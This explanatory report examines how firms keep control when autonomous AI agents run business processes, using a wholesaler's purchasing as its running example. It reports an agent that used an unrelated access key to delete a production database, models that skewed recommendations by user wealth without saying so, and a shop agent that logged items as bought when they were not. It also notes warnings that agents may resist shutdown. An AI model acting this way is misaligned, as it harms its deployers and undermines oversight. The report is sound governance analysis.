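# Human control over business processes delegated to autonomous AI agents

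## Business processes and the software that runs them

A business process is a set of linked activities that produces a result for an organisation, such as ordering stock or settling an insurance claim. Companies have run parts of their processes on software for decades, and for most of that time the software followed steps that people had laid out. An AI agent instead pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, without a person directing each step. A firm that puts an agent in charge of purchasing or customer service gives up some control over how the work proceeds. How much it gives up depends on details that are easier to see in a particular process.

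At a wholesaler of cleaning and catering supplies, for example, the purchasing process consists of choosing a supplier, agreeing a price, placing the order and paying the invoice. The firm places 1,000 orders a month, averaging $2,000 each, so it spends about $2 million a month through this process. Most orders are for the same item from the same supplier at the same price as last time. The rest need more work because, for example, a supplier has run out of stock or an invoice doesn't match the order.

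Dishwasher detergent is one of the more difficult products to reorder this week. The wholesaler has 90 cartons left and sells 15 a day, so its stock will last six days. It normally buys 200 cartons at $10 each from a regular supplier, which has just raised the price to $11.50.

### One order, four kinds of software

In a coded workflow, an analyst draws the process as a chart of steps and branches, and a program called a workflow engine moves each order along it. The wholesaler's chart might contain a rule that creates an order for 200 cartons whenever stock falls below 100, and another that sends the order to a buyer if the price has risen by more than 5%. The detergent's price is up 15%, so the order goes to the buyer. If nobody had thought of the price rule, the order would have gone out at $11.50. As Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) point out in *Agentic Business Process Management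 Systems*, software of this kind can in theory run without people, but it may have to halt or wait for human input when it meets a situation for which nobody wrote a procedure.

Robotic process automation (RPA) software imitates a person's clicks and keystrokes. Firms use it where two systems have no direct connection. If a wholesaler's detergent supplier takes orders only through its website, an RPA script can log in, enter the item number and quantity, submit the order and copy the confirmation number into the wholesaler's records. If the price has changed, the script will still submit the order unless somebody has added a check, and a redesign of the supplier's page may break the script. RPA can automate work in systems built for human users, but it still follows rules that people wrote beforehand.

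A predictive model learns from patterns in past data. The wholesaler could train one on several years of orders to estimate demand, or the chance that a supplier delivers late. Dumas and colleagues separate predictive tools, which estimate what will happen, from prescriptive ones, which also recommend an action. For the detergent, a prescriptive tool might estimate a 70% chance that the price falls back within a month and recommend buying half the usual quantity now. Nobody wrote that estimate in advance, but the buyer still reads it, decides what to do and places the order herself.

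An agent starts from a goal, such as keeping the catalogue in stock at the lowest cost, and limits, such as buying only from approved suppliers. After the price rise, it might ask two other approved suppliers for quotes. One offers $9.90 a carton but sells no fewer than 400 cartons. The other charges $10.20 and needs nine days to deliver, three days too long. So the agent splits the order, buying 60 cartons from the regular supplier and 140 from the slower one. The 60 cartons arrive in two days and extend the stock to ten days' sales. The order costs $2,118, compared with $2,300 for the whole quantity at the regular supplier's new price.

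Nobody at the wholesaler wrote a rule about splitting orders. An agent is attractive because it can handle cases nobody wrote a rule for, but this also means nobody can predict what it will do with the next awkward order. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto by researchers in process management and AI, warns that relying on large language models makes it uncertain how the software will function, and that this uncertainty is hard to test and debug.

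| Software | What people fix in advance | What remains open until run time |
|---|---|---|
| Coded workflow | The steps, their order and every branch | Which of the written branches applies |
| RPA | The exact clicks and fields | Only the data that the script copies |
| Predictive model | The question, the training data and the form of the answer | The estimate, and then the buyer's decision |
| AI agent | The goal, the tools and the limits | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop |

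### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces new text in response to input. The company that trains the model is the model developer. The organisation that uses an agent in its own process, here the wholesaler, is the deployer. The deployer supplies instructions that describe the goal and the rules, usually in ordinary language. The agent also has a memory, which holds a record of the current task and sometimes notes from earlier ones.

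Calvanese and colleagues define a tool as a means of extending an agent's capacity to reason, and to perceive and act on its environment. In purchasing, an agent might have tools to look up stock in a database, email a supplier for a quote, create a purchase order and release a payment. An agent without the payment tool can't pay anybody by that route, whatever its instructions contain.

An ordinary program, often called a harness, connects these parts and runs them in a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. One round goes like this:

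1. The harness assembles the instructions, the relevant memory and the latest information into one text and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns text. This may contain a request to use a tool, in a set format that names the tool and the values to enter.
3. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text for the next round.

The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of a request, or until the harness reaches a limit on rounds or spending. The detergent order might take seven tool calls: one each for the stock level, the sales rate and the regular supplier's price, two for the other quotes, and two for the purchase orders. Each result can change what the model requests next. If the slower supplier could have delivered in four days, there would have been no reason to split the order.

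The model only produces text, and a program outside it carries out requests such as payments, so a firm can put a check between the request and the action. The model also works only from its training and the text it is given. If last month's dispute with a supplier over damaged goods is not in the agent's memory, and no tool call retrieves it, the agent will not consider it in this month's decision.

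The word "agent" is also used more broadly than it is here. Calvanese and colleagues count people as agents, as well as programs that carry out tasks without deliberation, because they study how all of these work together. They add that a practitioner may call any tool with a language model inside it an agent. A chatbot that drafts an email for the buyer to send is not an agent in the sense used here, because it neither chooses nor takes the steps of the purchase.

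### Automation, autonomy and who runs the whole

Automation means carrying out predefined steps, while autonomy is how far an agent decides for itself when and how to act towards its goal. More automation does not necessarily mean more autonomy. The wholesaler's workflow engine can place hundreds of orders overnight with nobody watching, but it has no autonomy because it only follows predefined steps. An agent that chooses the suppliers and quantities has some autonomy, even if it must wait for a buyer to sign every order.

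How much autonomy an agent has depends in good part on how the firm writes its requirements. Calvanese and colleagues give the example of an agent that must reject student assignments handed in after the deadline. Its designers could tell it to retrieve the student's name and ID, record them in the database, and send an email. Or they could only prohibit it from deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student, and let it decide how to comply. The wholesaler has the same choice between "get three quotes and take the lowest" and "never pay more than 10% above the last price". Freedom to choose steps within explicit limits and goals set by the organisation is called framed autonomy.

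A process has several activities, which different performers can handle. Dumas and colleagues therefore classify a process by who performs each activity and who orchestrates the process, meaning who guides a case from start to finish and decides what happens next. A person, a rule-based system or an agent can fill either role.

A firm that "uses an agent in purchasing" could have any of three very different arrangements under this scheme. In the first, a buyer runs the detergent order herself and has an agent collect the quotes, so a human orchestrates the process and the agent performs one activity. In the second, a workflow engine sends every order through the same four activities and calls an agent only to match the invoice to the order. In the third, the agent runs the order from start to finish, using the RPA script to fill in the supplier's web form and asking a buyer to telephone a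 supplier who hasn't answered. The buyer performs that activity, but the agent determined that the call should happen.

Many firms will want to combine workflow engines, agents and people. Dumas and colleagues describe a triage pattern, which routes each case to the performer best suited to it. Routine reorders could go to the workflow engine, orders with a changed price to the agent, and a dispute with a long-standing supplier to a buyer. If an agent does the routing, though, it also influences which cases a person sees.

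The scheme comes from a position paper, which illustrates the extremes with a detective running a criminal investigation, welding robots in a car factory, and procurement agents that negotiate with suppliers and have authority to close the deal. The paper doesn't count how many real processes are close to each extreme.

### How widely firms use agents in late 2026

The official surveys mostly count firms that use AI of any kind. In the US, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey put that share at 24.6% of businesses for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to the series in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the average over recent rounds was 40.7%, according to a chart of the 22 October release in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The survey counts any use in any business function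 during the previous two weeks, so a company where someone drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one whose agent spends $2 million a month. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 66% of users relied on AI solely to augment tasks, though its data end in January. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees were using AI in June 2026. It breaks the figure down by technology but does not list agents separately.

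Surveys that ask about agents give widely different results. *AI Adoption Research*, by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is based on telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. It found that 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

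The year of fast adoption between the two surveys can't fully explain the difference in their results. About a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for billion-dollar organisations, which are a tiny fraction of all firms, while DSIT weighted its sample to represent businesses by size and sector. Respondents may also have understood "agent" differently. The safest reading is that scaled use of agents is now common among very large companies and much less common among small ones. There doesn't seem to be a precise figure for the whole economy in late 2026.

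McKinsey's respondents most often reported scaled agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, at roughly 10% to 12% each. Agents are less common in purchasing, although respondents in advanced manufacturing did report them in supply chain and inventory management. Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) reports that wholesalers are slower than the average US business to adopt AI at all. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes a firm in the region that was using AI for accounts payable and receivable, with a person overseeing it. This is close to the last activity in the wholesaler's process.

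Firms that run agents have tended to limit how much the agents can do on their own. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployments in detail and found that 16 followed a sequence people had defined beforehand. In one, the agent always looked up coverage, reviewed medical necessity and searched for risks, in that order, and had freedom only within each stage. A wider survey in the same study found that 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five.

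Those numbers date from December 2025, and the models have improved considerably since. Still, *Agentic AI in Industry* (May 2026) found similar caution in software development. Four of the twelve companies it covered gave agents bounded tasks such as code review and log analysis, and people, tests or other safeguards checked the output before it went further. No participant reported an agent completing a whole stage of the development pipeline by itself. A wholesaler that lets an agent handle an order from choosing the supplier to payment would be well ahead of that practice.

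## Who controls a process once an agent runs it

The process owner is the manager accountable for a process, who at the wholesaler is the head of purchasing. When a workflow engine places the orders, she has approved every step an order can go through, but when an agent places them, she has approved only its goal, tools and limits. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that an organisation cannot fully control such agents. It therefore adds explicit goals to the process specification, which the organisation can use to set guardrails on how agents make decisions.

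The table compares who makes four kinds of decision. "Advisory model" covers both predictive and prescriptive tools.

| Decision | Coded workflow | Advisory model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which steps an order goes through | Process owner, in advance | Buyer, order by order | Agent, within its tools and limits |
| What to do about an exception, such as a 15% price rise | Process owner, if she foresaw it; if not, the order stops or goes through unexamined | Buyer, with the model's advice | Agent, unless a limit sends the order to a buyer |
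| When an order goes out | Process owner, through a trigger such as stock below 100 cartons | Buyer | Agent, whenever it is running |
| How the process changes | Process owner, who approves a new chart | Process owner, though retraining the model also changes the advice | Whoever edits the instructions, memory or tools; the model developer, through updates; sometimes the agent itself |

The agent appears in the last row because some agents can change how they work. Calvanese and colleagues call this self-modification and list it among four abilities that agents in a managed process need. Even a simple agent can do a little of it. If it saves a note that a supplier delivered late, the note may lead it to order from another supplier next month.

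### Where the control goes

Some of the process owner's control passes to whoever writes the agent's instructions. If someone in the IT department writes "keep the catalogue in stock at the lowest cost", they have ranked price above a long relationship with a supplier, perhaps without noticing. The process owner has to approve a change to the price rule in a workflow chart, but nobody has to approve a new sentence in the agent's instructions unless the firm requires it, even though that sentence can affect all 1,000 orders a month.

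The model developer also gains influence, because an update to the model can change what the agent buys. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models choose one product to buy from a page of eight in a mock online shop. When Google replaced the preview version of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the official release, purchases shifted substantially between products. The preview had favoured the bottom row and the release favoured the top row, although the catalogue was the same. At the wholesaler, a shift like this would send money to different suppliers without anyone at the firm deciding to change them.

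If the agent shops on an online marketplace, the platform operator can also influence its choices. Allouah and colleagues attached an "Overall Pick" badge to products at random, so it carried no information about quality. The badge raised the chance of selection from 10% to 20% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to 24% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A product's position on the page also affected selection, and telling the models to ignore position did little to change that. Telling them to put price first weakened the badge's effect, so the deployer keeps some influence.

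Sellers can influence the agent through the text it reads. In a further experiment by the same team, an AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying model, with instructions not to invent features. The new text made no significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product and buying model. In the rest, the product's share of purchases rose by 9 to 24 percentage points. A detergent supplier who learned which phrases work on the wholesaler's agent might win orders without cutting the price, even if nobody at the wholesaler ever read them.

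These models date from 2025, and later models may have different preferences. Human buyers also favour trust badges and items at the top of a page, but one buyer's habits affect only one firm. Firms whose agents run on the same model may all acquire the same habits at once.

In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests shape an agent that supposedly serves its user. They warn that users may wrongly believe they alone control such an agent. Their essay is theoretical, and the shop experiments don't show that anybody intended the models' preferences. But a preference for the top row costs the head of purchasing the same amount whether or not anybody intended it.

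### The principal-agent problem

Economists studied this kind of difficulty, known as the principal-agent problem, long before AI agents existed. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. In economics and law, the agent is usually a person or firm, such as an employee, lawyer or contractor. The problem is that the agent may not do what the principal would have wanted, and the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does.

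In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the resulting costs, which they called agency costs, into three parts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their scheme to AI agents:

- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on checking the agent.
- Bonding costs are what the agent spends on giving assurance, for example when a buyer documents every quote she receives. For an AI agent, the counterpart is a built-in constraint on what it can do.
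- Residual loss is the value that the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from its own.

If the wholesaler's agent paid 1% more than a careful buyer would, the firm would lose $20,000 a month on $2 million of purchases. Checking each of the 1,000 orders for ten minutes would take a person about 167 hours a month, roughly a full-time job. If the checks recovered half the excess, the firm would pay a salary and still lose $10,000. Letting small orders through unchecked would reduce the salary cost but increase the remaining loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes each right that a firm grants an agent as a dial that trades the cost of checking against the remaining loss.

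An agent can serve its principal badly without acting in bad faith. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a principal and agent with identical incentives can still run into trouble if one knows things the other doesn't. For example, a purchasing agent that has no use for a supplier's free lunches may still buy the wrong detergent if it lacks information the business has. If both have the same information, the principal can in theory write a contract that makes even a selfish agent serve the principal's interests.

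The common law of agency, the body of judge-made rules on acting for others, governs the same relationship through duties. An agent must follow lawful instructions, stay within its authority, give the principal relevant information and act loyally. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard American summary of these rules, says that a computer program cannot at present be a legal agent. The rules can still help identify what goes wrong when someone delegates to a program, and the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses them this way.

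### Three difficulties with a purchasing agent

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) combines the economic theory of agency with the common law of agency. He finds that AI agents reproduce old problems of information asymmetry, discretionary authority and loyalty, and that agents complicate all three when they delegate work to other agents.

Information asymmetry begins before the agent places an order. The wholesaler knows that its agent runs on a capable general-purpose model, but not how well that model judges catering suppliers. Afterwards, the wholesaler can see that the agent split the detergent order and what it paid, but can't easily tell whether a fourth supplier, which the agent never asked, would have charged less. A human agent has a duty to disclose relevant facts she knows. Kolt notes that it is unclear how to apply such a duty to an AI agent, because how to find out what a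 model "knows", and whether it reports this accurately, is an open scientific question.

Discretionary authority is a problem because no instruction covers everything. "Keep the catalogue in stock at the lowest cost" doesn't settle whether the agent may sign a twelve-month contract or drop a supplier the firm has used for twenty years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve customers' tickets quickly and closes them unresolved. If the wholesaler told its agent to minimise the price per carton, the agent might buy 400 cartons at $9.90 every time and fill the warehouse. The law expects a human agent to infer what the principal reasonably wants, and sometimes to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often. But each question takes up some of the time the firm hoped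 to save.

AI agents can fail to serve their users' interests, even though they have no relatives in the detergent trade to favor, as a human buyer for the wholesaler might. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that they pursue interests of their own, but he observes that for-profit companies develop the most advanced agents.

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, measured one such failure. They gave 13 models access to the profiles and emails of invented consumers and had them recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. When a user asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. With GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was about $20. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything other than cost. Stating an exact price limit brought the gap close to zero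 for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Withholding the financial information largely removed the gap.

The study involved no real users and no companies, so it can't show that a purchasing agent spends more when its employer is doing well. But it does suggest two easy precautions. The wholesaler can write "no more than $11 a carton" instead of "cheaply", and keep the agent out of mailboxes that contain the firm's financial results.

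Some lawyers doubt that loyalty is the right word for software. In *AI Agents: Tools or … Actors?* (2025), a review of Kolt's article for the online journal Jotwell, Eliza Mik asks whether the real problem is ill-defined objectives, sloppy prompts or bad programming. The answer affects whether the deployer needs to replace a disloyal buying agent or rewrite a sloppy prompt. Priyanshu and colleagues measure only how a model's recommendations change with the information it receives, without taking a side on whether models have intentions. A firm can measure the same thing.

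### Why rewards, supervision and penalties lose force

An employer can offer a buyer a bonus for savings, review her work and dismiss her if she takes bribes. Kolt argues that all these methods may work less well on AI agents.

A bonus works by appealing to self-interest, but an AI agent has no use for money. Developers might one day build agents that care about their own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Incentives also address motivation, whereas AI agents often fail because they lack competence, as when one misreads an unfamiliar invoice.

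Kolt notes that agents can act faster and in greater numbers than people can monitor, but this is a minor problem at the wholesaler, where 1,000 orders a month come to about 50 per working day. Kolt's point that some decisions are hard to judge, even for an expert, applies more directly. Whether it was wise to split the detergent order, for example, depends on how the regular supplier reacts next month. Firms can have a second AI system monitor the first, but it may share the same weaknesses. Even when monitoring reveals a bad order, it may not prevent it.

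Dismissing a buyer for taking bribes deters other buyers because they fear the same penalty. Switching off an agent has no such effect on other agents, so penalties have to deter the people and companies behind the agent instead. Kolt cites an argument that AI producers may be highly sensitive to reputational damage, and a deployer can add to that pressure by choosing another supplier.

Kolt proposes three principles for governing agents in view of these gaps:

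- **Inclusivity**: agents should take account of interests beyond those of the immediate user. A purchasing agent that finds the cheapest detergent by choosing a heavily polluting factory would serve the wholesaler and fail this test.
- **Visibility**: outsiders and users should be able to see what agents do. The proposals he discusses include agent identifiers, activity logs, real-time surveillance and wider access for auditors to the underlying models.
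- **Liability**: the law should assign responsibility for harm among those who build, deploy and use agents, partly according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it.

Inclusivity and loyalty can conflict, since an agent that weighs the interests of the factory's neighbours may pay more for detergent than its principal would like. Kolt leaves open whose interests should count, and by how much. A single firm can do more about visibility than about the other two principles, because it can log its own agent's actions without waiting for legislators or model developers.

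### How control shifts while a person still signs

The wholesaler could try to keep control by having a buyer approve every order. On Monday morning her screen shows the agent's proposal to split the detergent order and save $182. She has 50 orders to get through, and this one looks sensible, so she approves it.

The agent has already shaped the buyer's decision. It ranked the split order first. It filtered the evidence, leaving out the $9.90 quote and the fact that nobody had asked the regular supplier to reconsider the price rise. It also made the split order the default, since approving it takes one click and any alternative requires a phone call. The buyer could have phoned the regular supplier and perhaps got the old price back, but nothing on the screen gave her a reason to.

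The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an article by the technology executive Tony Bader, takes its title from this gap between formal authority and real influence. People still visibly make the choices, but technology sets the conditions in which they make them. Bader notes that a signature records who was accountable for a decision, but not who shaped it. He expects the damage to grow over time. Buyers who mostly approve proposals may lose the expertise to recognise an exception, and junior staff may never acquire it.

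Xiankun Wu, the head of the AI company Kuse, reports something similar. In *I thought I was in control* (Ganglani, 2026), he says he believed he was in charge until he realised that "AI's cognitive influence has been everywhere". *Who's really in charge?* (2026), an account of a panel discussion by the Spanish business school Esade, warns that supervisors who merely validate AI systems' decisions have an illusion of control. These opinions and this personal account can't establish how often the problem occurs. How many bad proposals people catch also depends on how a firm designs the review.

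Bader recommends that firms record what the system ranked, filtered and set as the default, as well as who approved the result. At the wholesaler, the screen could list every quote the agent received and every approved supplier it didn't ask. He also wants employees to have a workable way to disagree. A firm makes agreeing easier than disagreeing if a buyer can approve with a click but has to justify each rejection in writing.

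Human staff also influence decisions this way. A junior buyer who prepares a shortlist for the head of purchasing ranks, filters and suggests a default, which gives her some of the same power over what her manager decides.

### The case that agents are easier to control than employees

Firms have always delegated work to people whose minds they can't read. A buyer may favour a friend, forget a discount, work badly at the end of the week or give a false reason for her choice. Her employer sees a CV and some references before hiring her, and only a fraction of her work afterwards. Even the *Restatement* accepts that a principal's control over a human agent will be incomplete. It would be odd to require more control over software than any firm has had over its staff.

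By that standard, an AI agent has many advantages. The wholesaler can test it on last year's orders before letting it spend money. It can also log every message and tool call, withhold the payment tool, and withdraw the agent within a minute, without notice or severance pay. At the Esade panel, Sergi Bastardas, who founded the AI company OrbioAI, argued that "we may be overestimating human judgment" and that AI systems can be more consistent and easier to trace. Kolt accepts part of this argument, noting that agents can produce detailed records automatically, developers can read their intermediate reasoning, and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people.

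This argument is probably right for routine orders within strict limits. It is weaker when the agent has to use judgement or can access more of the firm's systems than its task requires.

A business can test an agent before use more thoroughly than it can test a job applicant. Allouah and colleagues generated 500 scenarios for each product category, varying price, position and ratings at random, and no employer could put an applicant through that. But the results hold only for the version and conditions tested, and the same study found that an update reversed one model's preferences. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) puts it, the agent "is not fixed at the moment of delegation". The test conditions also have to be realistic. In the flight experiments by Priyanshu and colleagues, the gap between rich and poor users was near zero when models had only the subject lines of emails,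 and reached $175 for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it had the full text of two emails. A wholesaler that tested its agent with an empty mailbox could miss such an effect, so it needs to test with the data the agent will use in practice, and again after each update.

Full logging works well for actions because the harness can record every quote, price and purchase order, a fuller record than most firms have of a human buyer's day. At seven tool calls an order, the wholesaler's log would grow by about 7,000 entries a month, so someone has to decide which ones to read. The agent's reasons are harder to recover. Kolt cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached a decision. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues against the view that better technology will make AI agents fully observable, because seeing a model's internal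 states would still not reliably reveal its intent. Employees' explanations can also be unreliable, so the agent is no worse than a person in this respect. The wholesaler can still check the price and the supplier without knowing why the agent chose them.

Restrictions on an agent work only as well as the access controls that enforce them. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an IBM article, describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, had given a coding agent a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched for an access key and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The deletion destroyed the company's production database and its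 backups, and thirty hours later Crane was still working to restore service.

The account comes from Crane's own post, and a single case can't show how common such accidents are. An employee could have used the same key, but she might have asked first because she had her job to think of. The wholesaler's agent may have no payment tool, but if it can read a mailbox containing the accounts clerk's password, the firm hasn't prevented it from paying. To restrict the agent, the firm therefore has to remove keys and passwords from everything it can reach, as well as choose its tools.

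Of these advantages, being able to withdraw the agent at once depends most on the rest of the firm. Switching the agent off takes a moment, but it doesn't cancel the orders already placed, and somebody has to place the next ones. Kolt warns that stopping an agent may be costly or impractical where large sums depend on it, and that some agents may become capable of resisting shutdown. The wholesaler's problem is more ordinary, with 50 orders due tomorrow and six days' stock of detergent. It can stop the agent whenever it likes if it has kept a buyer who knows the suppliers and a workflow engine that can handle routine reorders. If it let both go to save money, it may leave a faulty agent running to avoid empty shelves.

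## Deciding what to delegate and setting the agent's limits

The wholesaler doesn't have to hand over purchasing in one piece. It can let the agent collect quotes, for example, and leave long contracts to its buyers. One guide to decisions of this kind is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Version 1.5 came out in May 2026 and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes it as guidance, and most of its recommendations are things that organisations "should consider". The head of purchasing can turn them into three steps:

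1. Rate each activity by how much it can affect, whether the firm can undo it, and how much the agent decides for itself.
2. Choose how closely a person is involved in that activity.
3. Fix the action space, which is the full range of actions the agent is technically able and permitted to take.

### Rating each activity

IMDA divides risk into impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). The scope of an activity affects the impact. For example, an agent that can write to the stock database might record 900 cartons of detergent instead of 90, while a read-only agent can't corrupt the database.

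An action's impact also depends on how easily it can be reversed. IMDA warns that an action may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, as a contract or a sale does. The wholesaler can delete a purchase order from its own system, but a supplier that has already loaded 400 cartons onto a lorry will probably still expect payment.

Autonomy mainly affects how likely something is to go wrong, because an agent that chooses every step is less predictable than one that follows a written procedure. IMDA also lists other factors, including task complexity, exposure to untrusted web pages and reliance on an agent run by an outside vendor.

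Dayos, a Singapore software company, used a similar method when it gave its internal IT requests to an agent. It scored every type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether the firm could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. IMDA's account reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate, and Dayos sells the platform on which the agent runs.

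The rating can also show that an activity doesn't need an agent. IMDA notes that fixed workflows may suit some uses better, and the wholesaler's routine reorders are probably among them.

### How reliable agents are

The head of purchasing can start from published tests when judging likelihood. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Reordering detergent is much easier than most freelance projects, so the wholesaler should expect a far higher success rate. Agents are improving so quickly that a rating from last year is probably out of date.

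A process that runs 1,000 times a month needs an agent that is consistent as well as capable, and small error rates compound over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time. The detergent order took seven tool calls. At 99% per call, all seven would succeed 93% of the time, so about 68 of the 1,000 monthly orders would contain an error. At 99.9% per call, about seven would.

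In practice, an agent's errors are not independent. The agent may notice that a tool call failed and try again, but an early mistake can also make every later step wrong. IMDA's example is an invented stock figure that leads an agent to reorder far too much. An early check, such as a program that compares the agent's stock figure with the database, therefore prevents more damage than the same check at the end.

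The best-documented trial of an agent running a whole business is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a version of its Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the agent lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a record of what it had paid for its stock. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

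Anthropic found that making the agent follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. The agent had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic never gave the agent access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before buying anything.

The agent remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they talked the agent into giving away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard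 Lessons* (2026).

Anthropic also put a second agent in charge of the first, as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suggests that the two agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model. A wholesaler that has one agent check another's orders could face the same problem.

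Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since moved on to larger businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, as saying of the vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Before the conference where he said this, about 25 Fortune journalists had sent requests to another of the company's agents. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson acknowledged that it does well with a single task but struggles with a hundred in parallel.

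The results have been worse in shops and cafés. The agent running a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Another agent started running a store in San Francisco with $100,000 and had $60,000 left about five months later, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). New shops often lose money, and no human manager ran a comparable store alongside it, so the loss doesn't prove that a person would have done better.

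These trials suggest that the wholesaler's agent will do best on orders with a set procedure and an honest supplier. The wholesaler should test the agent with 50 orders at once, as on a normal day, and with a supplier who lies.

### Choosing a level of human involvement

Once the firm has rated an activity, it can choose how closely a person should follow the agent's work. IMDA distinguishes four levels:

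- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before any payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures, such as for a payment above a set amount.
- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

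The wholesaler could use several of these levels within one process:

| Activity | What it can affect | Can the firm undo it? | How much the agent decides | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting quotes | Information and a few emails | Mostly | Whom to ask, and what | Agent operates, human observes |
| Ordering after a supplier raises its price | One order and some stock | Often, until the goods leave | Supplier, quantity and timing | Agent operates, human approves |
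| Agreeing new delivery terms with a regular supplier | Many future orders | With difficulty | What to offer | Agent and human collaborate |
| Signing a twelve-month contract | A year's spending on a product | Rarely | Almost everything | Agent proposes, human operates |

The third level works only if the firm has defined the critical steps well. After a price rise, for example, the wholesaler might require approval for orders above $5,000 and let the rest through. Approval also depends on how well people review the orders, and a firm that expects tired buyers to catch every mistake has probably chosen the wrong level.

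Larger organisations have tied the level of agency to the controls they have in place. The drug company MSD defines five levels of agency, and won't enable the highest ones until it has a program that enforces its policies while the agents run. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on the sources of a client's wealth, but only a predefined workflow can start them, and people make every decision. Both accounts appear in IMDA's guide and come from the companies themselves.

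A firm can also begin at a stricter level than it expects to need. In October 2025, Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Over the following months, it built central logging and a list of permitted tools, then began to widen access. The wholesaler could start with one product category, such as paper towels, where a bad order does little harm.

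### Instructions and permissions

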